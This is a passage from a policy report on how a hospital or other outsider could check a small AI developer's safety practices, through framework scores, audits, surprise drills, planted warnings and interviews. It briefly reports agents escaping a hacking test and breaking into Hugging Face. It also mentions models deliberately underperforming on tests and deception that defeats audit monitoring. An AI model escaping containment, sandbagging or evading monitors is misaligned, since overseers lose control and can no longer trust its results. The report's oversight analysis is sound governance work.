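| Median company | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and finding these is supposed to be the strength of a skilled informal team.

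The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from Campos and colleagues' proposal, which borrows from aviation and nuclear power. Some people at SaferAI worked on both the proposal and the scoring. SaferAI also helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it.

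But the scores don't measure how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong practices may score too low if its document is short, and that one may score too high if it writes detailed promises and breaks them. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

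The 40-person company would have no score because it has no framework. A company that did no safety work would also have no score, so the hospital couldn't use this method to tell them apart.

### Is the company following its framework?

Homewood and colleagues describe compliance reviews that vary widely in depth. In the most basic version, an accounting firm reads organisation charts and published policies, and the company announces that a review took place. The company doesn't delay any releases to wait for the result. Such a review would tell the hospital almost nothing. In a more ambitious version, an accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm jointly review the company every 12 months, interviewing staff and reading internal reports. The company delays some releases until it complies in a few key areas.

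The two firms would work together because neither has all the skills needed. Large accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews and of keeping clients' secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, according to Homewood and colleagues, had never done a compliance review.

Vague wording can make a commitment impossible for any reviewer to check. Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which it could not breach even if it never asked for any. California's fines for violating a framework may encourage such wording, because they give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

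Coglianese and Lazer argue that if a regulator forces firms to carry out any plan they write but doesn't require them to write one, some will avoid planning. Massachusetts required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans anyway.

That worked because using fewer chemicals can save a firm money. Delaying a model usually costs money, so an AI developer has less reason to act on its plan unless somebody checks.

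### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. At each higher level, the auditors see more and accept fewer claims without checking them. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
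| 1 (limited) | Test one system for a few weeks, read some internal documents and interview key staff | Practice that differs from the documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests, reading records of decisions and interviewing staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
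| 3 (high) | Work with the company for years, with full access to models, people and records of training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Monitor continuously, inspect hardware and make unannounced visits | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

When the proposal came out in January 2026, only the first level was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the top two might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend the first level for any developer whose models are within a year of the state of the art, and the second for the most advanced developers.

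The first level would cost between 1.5% and 3% of the $20 million that Arcee AI spent on its 2025 models. But an audit can become misleading within weeks if the system changes. Auditing every model would cost a company that released one every 12 weeks between $1.3 million and $2.6 million a year, which Discovery Loop could afford but a developer with $10 million could not.

A first-level audit usually reveals little about the company as a whole, because a large developer has many models and teams that the audit doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing except develop the audited system. The 40-person company nearly fits that description, so it would get more assurance for its money than OpenAI would.

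The auditors would still need to examine models that customers never see. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have examined that model.

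Auditors also need to be independent. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors have an incentive to be lenient with the clients who pay them, so a regulator has to check both the firm and its auditor. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An AI audit firm with five equal clients would exceed both thresholds, because each client would supply 20% of its fees.

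### Who checks in California?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call California's approach "trust but verify" in a November report of that name for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Under Senate Bill 53, large developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think the law could produce the evidence needed for later laws. But California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports, and they say it needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

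The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions.

ARI's objection is fair, because the law requires large developers to send the state information but not to allow an audit. The state can compare a company's framework with its incident reports, but it might never learn that engineers had skipped a test. For a developer below the law's compute threshold, the state has no framework to compare. Customers, investors and insurers would have to do their own checking.

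### Testing a team without warning

An evaluator can't learn much about an unwritten practice by reading, so she has to watch the team deal with a problem. European financial regulators already do something similar, although the banks they test also have many written rules.

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run a realistic attack on a financial firm's live computer systems. The testers study who might attack the firm, then imitate them. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems aren't told until the attack is over. They then review it with the testers to see which alarms went off and how people responded.

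Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years (Springlex, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022). The testers' attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers then have four weeks to report, and the firm has ten weeks for the joint review and the defenders' own report, according to the online guide *DORA Article 26*.

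Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, don't have to undergo these attacks, and neither do certain other firms that follow a simplified set of rules. The law's preamble, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, says that microenterprises should balance security against their resources and overall risk when deciding what to test and how often. The regulation reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* still requires firms under the simplified rules to have a security testing plan and carry it out.

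The way regulators choose which firms to test with simulated attacks is a good model for AI, because it depends partly on how much damage a failure would do, not on size alone. A 40-person developer with a dangerous model could face the full test even if a larger developer with a harmless model did only basic checks.

The hospital's evaluator could run a much smaller version. The chief executive agrees that she may hold a drill at any time in the next three months. At two o'clock one night, she rings the person on call and says that customers' accounts show the model breaking into other machines. She times how long it takes to get the model offline. The drill uses a practice copy so that customers don't lose their service.

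An outside assessor would learn most by running a drill in a week when the company's best people are away. If the drill takes four minutes when the head of training is on call but two hours when he is on a plane, the company is depending on one person and does not yet have an organisational capability.

An evaluator could plant a warning to test whether people notice trouble without a phone call to alert them. For example, she could add a few lines to a test log that make it look as though the model had used a stray password. She would separately record how long it took for someone to notice, for the news to reach the tester and for the chief executive to act, since a team could notice quickly but still take too long to act.

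Planting false evidence in safety records is risky, so at least one person at the company has to know where it is. That person must reveal it before anyone makes a real release decision. The evaluator also shouldn't plant evidence so often that staff start to assume every alarming result is fake.

### How many planted problems are enough?

A mediocre team can look excellent if it is tested only a few times. If a team has an 80% chance of catching each planted problem, independently of the others, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of catching five out of five. The table compares this team with weaker and stronger ones.

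| Share of problems the team catches | Passes 5 out of 5 | Passes 10 out of 10 | Passes 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A third of teams that miss one problem in five would still get a perfect score on five tests. With twenty tests, nearly all of them would miss at least one problem, but requiring a perfect score would then be too strict, because almost two-thirds of teams that catch 95% of problems would also fail.

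The evaluator could allow two misses in 20. A team that catches 95% of problems would then pass 92% of the time, and a team that catches 80% would pass 21% of the time. How many misses to allow depends on how much harm a miss could cause. If one missed warning could let the model break into a hospital's network, the hospital may prefer a stricter limit, even if some good teams fail.

These figures also assume that the problems are varied. If all 20 are stray passwords, the team will soon start looking for passwords, and the evaluator will learn little about whether the team would notice a model that had deliberately done badly on a test. At a small company, news of the first planted warning will spread quickly, so the evaluator could plant five problems per release cycle, mixed in with ordinary work, which would give her about 20 in a year.

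### Watching ordinary work

People behave differently in an emergency, so an evaluator should also observe ordinary work. Airlines do this with line operations safety audits, which US airlines and researchers at the University of Texas developed in the 1990s. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and notes the difficulties, the pilots' mistakes and how the pilots deal with both. Pilots can refuse to take part. The observer doesn't record their names, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

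These audits commonly find mistakes on flights that land safely, including some that the pilots never noticed. An airline that looked only at its accidents would miss these mistakes. The audits also show where experienced crews have stopped following a written procedure, sometimes because the procedure is poor.

The hospital's evaluator could sit in on the meeting where the company decides whether to release its next model. She might note whether anyone asks why a score is so low, whether the tester speaks before or after the chief executive, and what happens when the tester disagrees with him. She could also see things that a framework would not show, such as the chief executive saying that the launch date is fixed before the tester has presented her results.

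The people in the meeting know the evaluator is there and may behave differently. Coglianese and Lazer point out that an inspector can check expensive equipment, such as a refrigerator, with an occasional visit, because a firm can't install it just for the day. Checking a routine habit, such as keeping surfaces clean, may take an almost constant presence, because firms may do it only while the inspector is watching. Listening to a colleague's objections is also a habit, so a single polite meeting proves little. The evaluator would do better to attend several meetings and choose some of them at short notice.

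### Asking people separately

Interviews require fewer resources. The evaluator could speak separately to four people at the company and ask each who can stop a release, what result would stop it, and what happened the last time a model did something alarming. If the company has a shared practice, their answers should match.

An outsider can ask four staff members separately who can stop a release. If there are three plausible answers and everyone guesses at random, all four will agree only about 4% of the time (3 × (1/3)⁴). Agreement is therefore decent evidence that they share an understanding, unless they rehearsed the answer or everyone would naturally guess the chief executive. It doesn't show that they act on that understanding. To check that, the outsider could ask to see the messages staff sent on the day of the last incident and compare them with what people remember.

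Staff may not tell a reviewer everything. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the money employees stand to make if the company does well. They suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and strong protection for people who report problems. They also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior managers.

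Anonymity is hard to provide at a small company. If the evaluator reports that "a member of staff" thinks the hacking tests are inadequate, all 40 people will know who said it, because only one of them runs those tests. A reporting channel that goes to the chief executive has the same weakness. A small developer could instead pay an outside lawyer or evaluator to receive complaints and let them go directly to the board.

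An outsider can test that channel too, by sending a harmless made-up complaint through it and timing the reply. An empty inbox could mean that nobody is worried, nobody trusts the channel or nobody knows it exists. Asking ten employees how they would use it would help the outsider tell which.

### Comparing the two kinds of check

| | Reviewing a written framework | Testing an unwritten practice |
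|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for reading the document, high for a full audit | Low for interviews and drills, high for a long simulated attack |
| How a company could cheat | Write vaguely, or tidy up its records before the review | Find out when the test is coming, or rehearse the answers |
| Secrets at risk | Internal reports, security plans | Live systems, private conversations |
| How long the findings last | Until the framework, the model or the way staff work changes | Until key people leave or the model changes |
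| Who can do it | Accountants and lawyers, with help from AI experts | AI and security experts, with help from skilled interviewers |

Testing a practice can be cheaper than a formal audit. Suppose an outside expert charges a hypothetical $3,000 a day and needs a day to prepare each planted warning. Twenty warnings would cost $60,000, a fifth of the lowest estimate for a first-level audit. However, the test would cover much less than an audit because it would show only how well the team notices warnings.

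Homewood and colleagues warn that a compliance review may be too expensive for smaller AI companies, because some of the costs stay the same however narrow the review is. Somebody has to negotiate the terms, find the documents and sit through interviews, and at the 40-person company that would often be the tester. Small developers could avoid some of the preparation by sharing an evaluator who already knows the standard tests.

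Every outsider with access is also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce the risk by having reviewers work on its premises and logging every file they open. Reading a published framework is much safer but much less informative.

Findings about a small team's work can go out of date when someone leaves, even if the company's written framework stays the same. If an evaluator watches the team's tester catch 19 problems out of 20 and she then leaves, the evaluator has to start again. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit should state the conditions under which its findings hold, such as the version of the model. For a team that relies on unwritten practice, those conditions should also include the names of the people whose work the evaluator tested.

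### Does the evaluator need a written standard anyway?

Someone could object that all these tests require a standard. The evaluator can't say that a drill went badly unless somebody has decided how fast the company must respond, and once that is written down, the company has a written framework.

The objection is partly right, because somebody does have to write something down. But a standard for results can leave the method open. The Department of Agriculture, for example, sets limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in meat and lets each plant make its own plan for preventing contamination. The hospital could write a standard for the 40-person company in the same way:

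- Whoever is on call can take any model offline within ten minutes.
- The tester hears about a planted warning within a day.
- Any four employees, asked separately, name the same person as able to stop a release.

The company could meet these requirements with a manual, a wall chart or a habit of calling out to colleagues. The hospital would also learn something by applying the same page of requirements to a supplier with a thick manual. An outsider could have staged three safety problems before one of OceanGate's practice dives and found out in a morning whether anyone would follow the manual and cancel the dive.

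A standard for judgement is harder to write. Ten minutes is a clear limit for taking a model offline, but if the team decides to release a model that scored 48% on its hacking tasks, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether that was the right decision. She could give the team early test results from another developer's model, with the name removed, and ask whether they would release it. If she chooses a model that later broke into somebody's network, she can see whether the team notices the signs in the results. One case proves little, for the same reason that five planted warnings prove little, and so far few developers have published enough about their incidents for her to put together 20 cases.

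## Which safety functions need a written process

The hospital's page of requirements lets the 40-person company choose its own methods, so someone at the company still has to decide which ones to write down.

### Six questions to ask about each job

A company can sort its safety functions by asking six questions about each one:

- How often do people do it? A rare job needs a written process more than a daily one.
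- How much do cases vary? If they vary a lot, people should write down what each case taught them, but a long list of fixed steps will often be wrong.
- Is feedback quick and clear? People can't correct a mistake they never hear about.
- Can the company undo an error?
- Does the person who decides gain from one answer? If so, the company should set the limit before anyone knows the result.
- Must an outsider be able to check it?

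The questions about frequency, variety and feedback come from Zollo and Winter's theory of how organisations learn. The other three questions come from the evidence on irreversible releases, commercial pressure and outside checks. Combining the two sets is this report's own idea, and nobody has tested whether companies that use the combined set are safer.

If people do a job every day and see their mistakes at once, they can usually manage without a written process. But if an error is permanent and the person deciding gains from making it, the company should write down a limit however much practice that person has had. The answers therefore shouldn't be added up into a score.

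The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also considers irreversibility when describing which dangers belong in a safety framework. These are severe, large-scale harms that could be sudden or permanent, that have a credible way of occurring, and that a model makes more likely than existing tools do. A small developer whose model poses no such danger has little reason to write down much of its safety process.

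The table applies the six questions to a company that has a potentially dangerous model and makes a release every 12 weeks.

| Function | How often? | Do cases vary? | Quick, clear feedback? | Can it undo an error? | Does the decider gain from one answer? | Must outsiders check? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting new threats | Weekly | A lot | No | Usually, before release | A little | Seldom | Skill, with short notes |
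| Testing models | Weekly | Somewhat | Not for missed dangers | Usually, before release | Somewhat | Yes, for final results | Write the core tests, leave the rest to skill |
| Deciding on release | Four times a year | Somewhat | No | Not once the weights are public | Strongly | Yes | Write the limits and who may halt |
| Securing weights | Daily | Little | No, a theft can go unseen | No | Somewhat | Yes | Write who has access and where copies are |
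| Monitoring use | Constantly | A lot | Sometimes | Partly | Somewhat | Sometimes | Write what calls for action, leave the rest to skill |
| Responding to incidents | Rarely | A lot | Only in drills | Partly | Somewhat | Yes | Write the first steps and contacts |
| Hearing dissent | Rarely | A lot | No | Partly | Strongly | Yes | Write the channel and the protection |
| Reporting outside | Rarely | Somewhat | No | Partly | Strongly | Yes | Write who reports what, to whom and when |

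### What to write down

The chief executive gets little feedback on whether a release was dangerous and usually gains by approving it, so the company should write down the limits and who can halt a release. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five large developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. It recommends deciding in advance what a result can lead to, such as going ahead, strengthening the safeguards or withholding the release. This helps a small team because a tester who can propose a safer kind of release doesn't have to argue for cancelling the launch.

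The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has simpler rules on who is responsible for risk at small and medium-sized firms. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee. At larger companies, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products. Smaller firms also need at least one executive to monitor risk, but the chapter doesn't repeat that ban for them. A 40-person company might therefore give the job to its head of training, who wants the model released, but someone with less to gain from the release would be a better choice.

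Protecting model weights takes a written process, even though engineers handle them every day in much the same way, because a thief may leave no trace and the company can't get the weights back. The code calls for a secure register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and a check at least every six months on who can reach them. If the register lists four copies and somebody finds a fifth, the company knows that something is wrong. The company also needs the register when an engineer leaves, so that it knows which access to remove.

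An incident sheet should cover the first hour: how to take the model offline, whom to call, and how to stop the computers from deleting their logs. After that, incidents differ too much for fixed steps to help. According to the code, information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the company knows it needs it. For example, if the company deletes its logs after a week and learns of a break-in after two, it can't find out what the model did.

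Deadlines are another reason to prepare the sheet early, because finding out which office to contact could use up much of the time allowed. Developers that follow the code must make a first report within two days if their model led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including stolen weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer too small for these rules could adopt the same deadlines for telling its customers.

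*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce the risks from such models. They rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective, with 70% to 91% agreeing that these measures work, depending on the type of risk. The survey measured opinion, not actual reductions in harm. But a company usually has a reason to keep quiet about an incident, so a written duty to report, assigned to a named person, is sensible even if it helps less than the experts think.

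Dissent is harder to judge from results, because staff who raise no objections with the chief executive may be content or afraid. The company should write down whom staff can contact outside the chain of command, how soon they will get an answer, and a promise not to punish them. The code lists signs that this is working, such as staff using the channels and managers acting on what they hear. A written promise wouldn't have made OceanGate's founder listen, but the people he dismissed could have shown it to a lawyer.

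### What to leave mostly to skill

Spotting new threats, exploratory red teaming and designing experiments all depend on following up surprises quickly. Testers would follow up fewer surprises if they had to get a plan approved first.

She should still keep notes. Five lines are enough: the date, the model version, what she tried, what happened and what surprised her. If she leaves, her successor can see what she covered. Notes also make it harder for the company to forget an awkward result.

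The company also needs a fixed core of tests so that it can compare its models, but the timing can be more flexible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that anyone can copy, includes a light test each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles. If a 12-week training run proceeds at a steady pace, the last doubling takes the final six weeks. A company that relied on this trigger alone could go that long without a test, just when the model is most capable. The tester's habit of trying the model every week is better because it avoids this gap.

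Some of the template's other triggers, such as giving a model new tools or giving a new team access to it, are worth writing down because a small team could easily forget them.

### Where the verdicts are open to dispute

The verdict on spotting new threats is the easiest to challenge. Cases vary a lot and feedback is poor, which under Zollo and Winter's theory is a reason to write more of the process down. The European Commission's code also requires developers to follow a structured process of listing possible risks, analysing them and developing scenarios for each one. A team that relies on instinct will tend to look for the kinds of danger its members already know.

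But the benefit Zollo and Winter describe comes mainly from working through ideas in writing, and the tester gets some of that from her notes. A reasonable compromise is an hour-long session before each release. Several people would first write down their own worries and then compare them with a standard list, because if they started with the list, they might think only of what was on it.

Whether monitoring needs a written process depends on how many customers the company has. An engineer with ten business customers can read unusual conversations herself and phone the customer, but with a million users she needs written rules so that her colleagues treat the same behaviour alike. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't see most of the use.

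Some developers could also write less about securing weights. An access list is still worthwhile for a company that plans to publish its model in a fortnight, because if someone steals the weights first, the company loses the chance to decide against publication. The list matters much less if anyone can already download a more capable model.

### What a small company can buy or share

A small developer doesn't have to identify every danger itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, each of its members' frameworks covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. The developer could start with these and add any dangers specific to its own model. It can also copy the METR template for free, although METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

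Developers can also share tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, written and checked by scientists who had, or were close to finishing, a doctorate in virology. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, gives the test free to organisations with a record of work on AI safety or biosecurity, including model developers. A start-up without such a record might have to find a partner that has one.

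Harder tests can be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. No 40-person company should pay for that alone, but 20 companies could split the cost at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

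A shared test becomes less useful if developers train their models on it. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and gives developers only summary scores for the rest, so they can't work out which questions to train on.

Small developers can also buy part of their security. A cloud provider can guard the building, encrypt the stored weights and record who opens them. But it will let in anyone with a valid login, including an engineer who moved to another project last month, unless someone at the developer removes her access.

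### What evaluators offer small developers

Evaluators have worked mainly with large companies. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as its partners in piloting risk assessments. SecureBio's published terms set no minimum size for developers, but they don't describe a cheaper service for small ones. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover its costs, wants versions of the model without safety filters, and may decline a job if it can't prevent misuse of its tests. A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from the public report, but not unfavourable findings.

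Even large developers often give evaluators little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The European code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Axios reports that testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit.

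A small developer could therefore attract an evaluator by offering better conditions than the big companies do. This is easiest for a company that plans to publish its weights. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: asking the model questions, seeing some of its internal workings, and seeing all of them with permission to retrain it. Developers often refuse the deepest access because the evaluator might leak their secrets, but a company that will soon publish its weights has much less to lose by granting it.

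The 40-person company would still need staff time to set up that access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate. That person should be someone other than the tester.

Small signatories to the European code can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations, but the Office says only that it may provide some. In February 2026, the Office chose a group led by FAR.AI to supply technical help, including ready-made biological tests from SecureBio (2026). The contract is for the Office's own work, but the tests could help small developers considerably if they also received them.

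A signatory that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Otherwise signatories could use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse to skip the check.

### Who decides to stop?

A developer can pay outside testers to find dangers, but it still has to act on what they find. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often set the scope of outside tests themselves and that nothing requires them to act on the results. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give evaluators access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

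A company could go further and give an outsider a veto by contract. That would help if the chief executive controls the board, and it is probably the closest a company can come to outsourcing the decision. But the company would still choose the outsider, decide what the veto covers and be able to renegotiate the contract, so the veto would be a real check only if the company's leaders wanted one before they needed it.

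Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. Whoever has the authority to halt a release should therefore also be able to halt a training run or take away a model's tools.

### Should the 40-person company publish its weights?

Suppose the company has a new coding model and wants to let anyone download it. In January, before training began, it agreed on this page:

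1. The tester runs our 100 hacking tasks on the version with the fewest safeguards, after a week of trying to make it as good at them as possible.
2. If she suspects that a failed run is misleading, we count it as solved until someone has rerun it.
3. At 40% or less, we may publish the weights. Above 40% and up to 50%, customers may use the model only on our servers. Above 50%, no customer gets it.
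4. An outside evaluator gets 20 working days to test whether the model helps with biological weapons. If the evaluator advises against publication, or we can't find one, the weights stay on our servers.
5. We treat a missing result as a failure.
6. The tester, the head of training and the board member for safety can each halt a release. Only the board member can lift a halt, and she must write down why.
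7. Two people check that the files we upload are the ones we tested.
8. We can change this page at any time, but the change applies only to models we haven't started training.

The percentages are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own. The limit is lower for publishing weights than for hosted use because the company can't take published weights back. The last item prevents the chief executive from raising a limit a week before a release.

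Testing the version with few safeguards matters because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. Safeguards also vary widely between models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusal rates for dangerous biology questions ranged from below 10% to almost 100% across 52 models.

In June the model solves 36 of the 100 hacking tasks, which is under the limit. But the tester notices that in nine of the failed runs the model gave up after its first error. She has learned to distrust failures like these, so she marks them as suspect. Counting them as solved brings the provisional score to 45%, and nobody can publish the weights until someone has rerun those nine tasks.

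She gives the model clearer instructions and tries again. It solves six of the nine, which brings the score to 42%. Under its rule, the company can let customers use the model on its servers but can't let them download it. The chief executive is disappointed, but the company can still launch the model.

He could fairly object that the result is very close. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the model's true ability might be below 40%, but it might equally be above 50%. If the company hosts the model for 12 weeks, it can run more tasks, watch how customers use the model and reconsider.

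Suppose the company has no written rule. The tester gets the same 36% and has the same doubts about the nine runs. She tells the head of training straight away, reruns those runs that afternoon and gets the same 42%. So far the informal company has done just as well, because the discovery depended on her skill.

Then the team has to decide what a score of 42% means for the release. The chief executive says the previous model scored 33% and caused no trouble. The head of training points out that a rival has published a model that scores 41%. The tester thinks 42% is too high for a public release, but can't say why 39% would have been acceptable. All three have reasonable arguments, and the company has already told customers it will release the weights on Friday.

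They might still make the right decision. The tester might notice that all six extra tasks involved stolen passwords and persuade everyone to wait. An informal team could also avoid a needless delay. If the hacking tasks had leaked into the training data, a 42% score might reflect memory instead of skill, and the team could take that into account at once. Under the written rule, it would have to host the model until it had built new tasks.

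The unwritten process is weaker because nobody can tell afterwards whether the team would have accepted 42% if no customers had been waiting. The written rule can also fail if the chief executive pressures the tester not to mark runs as suspect. The rule names the tester as someone who can halt the release, which makes that pressure easier to recognise but doesn't remove it.

### What the minimum costs

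The company needs five short documents: the release rule, an incident sheet, a list of who can access the model weights, and one page each on raising concerns and reporting to outsiders. The figures below are illustrative.

| Work in the first year | Staff-days |
|---|---|
| Writing five documents, at two days each | 10 |
| Revising them during the year | 10 |
| Drills | 10 |
| Total | 30 |

If 40 people each work 220 days a year, the company has 8,800 staff-days, so 30 staff-days is about 0.3% of the total. A monthly two-hour drill for three people would take nine eight-hour staff-days a year, so 10 is a reasonable allowance. If each document took five days instead of two, the total would rise from 30 staff-days to 45, or 0.5%.

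This covers only the writing, revision and practice. The evaluations and safeguards cost far more, and a company with a dangerous model needs them whether or not it writes anything down.

The company-wide average also doesn't show how the work is divided among staff. If the tester did half of it, she would spend 15 days on it, or nearly 7% of her working year. The chief executive and a lawyer should write the page on raising concerns, and an engineer can keep the access list. The tester is needed mainly for the release rule.

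### When to write more

Five pages may be enough for a 40-person company in one office, but some changes alter the answers to the six questions. The company should decide in advance which changes will prompt a review of its documents.

| Change | Why habit is no longer enough | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains a new capability, such as running programs | Experience with earlier models may not apply | A test and a limit for the new danger, and new incident steps |
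| Rapid hiring | Most newcomers learn from other newcomers | A page of unwritten habits, such as showing surprisingly low scores to the tester |
| A second site | People no longer overhear each other's problems | Who is on call at each site, and who can halt a release while the other site is asleep |
| A plan to publish weights | The company can't undo an error | A stricter release limit and a final check of the files |
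| A near miss | An existing habit or safeguard nearly failed | A short account of what happened and one change to a document |

Each trigger should be specific enough to notice. "Rapid hiring" could mean that a quarter of the staff have joined since the last drill. In a company of 40, that is ten people, any of whom might be on call during the next incident. A new capability is harder to define, but an obvious time to check is when the model is given a new tool.

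The triggers should also include events at other companies. Under the European Commission's code, developers reassess their frameworks after a near miss, even one involving another company's similar model, if it suggests that one of their own models poses an unacceptable risk. They also reassess them every 12 months, and record how and why they changed them. The 40-person company could likewise add a line to its release rule whenever it reproduces a rival's incident on its own model.
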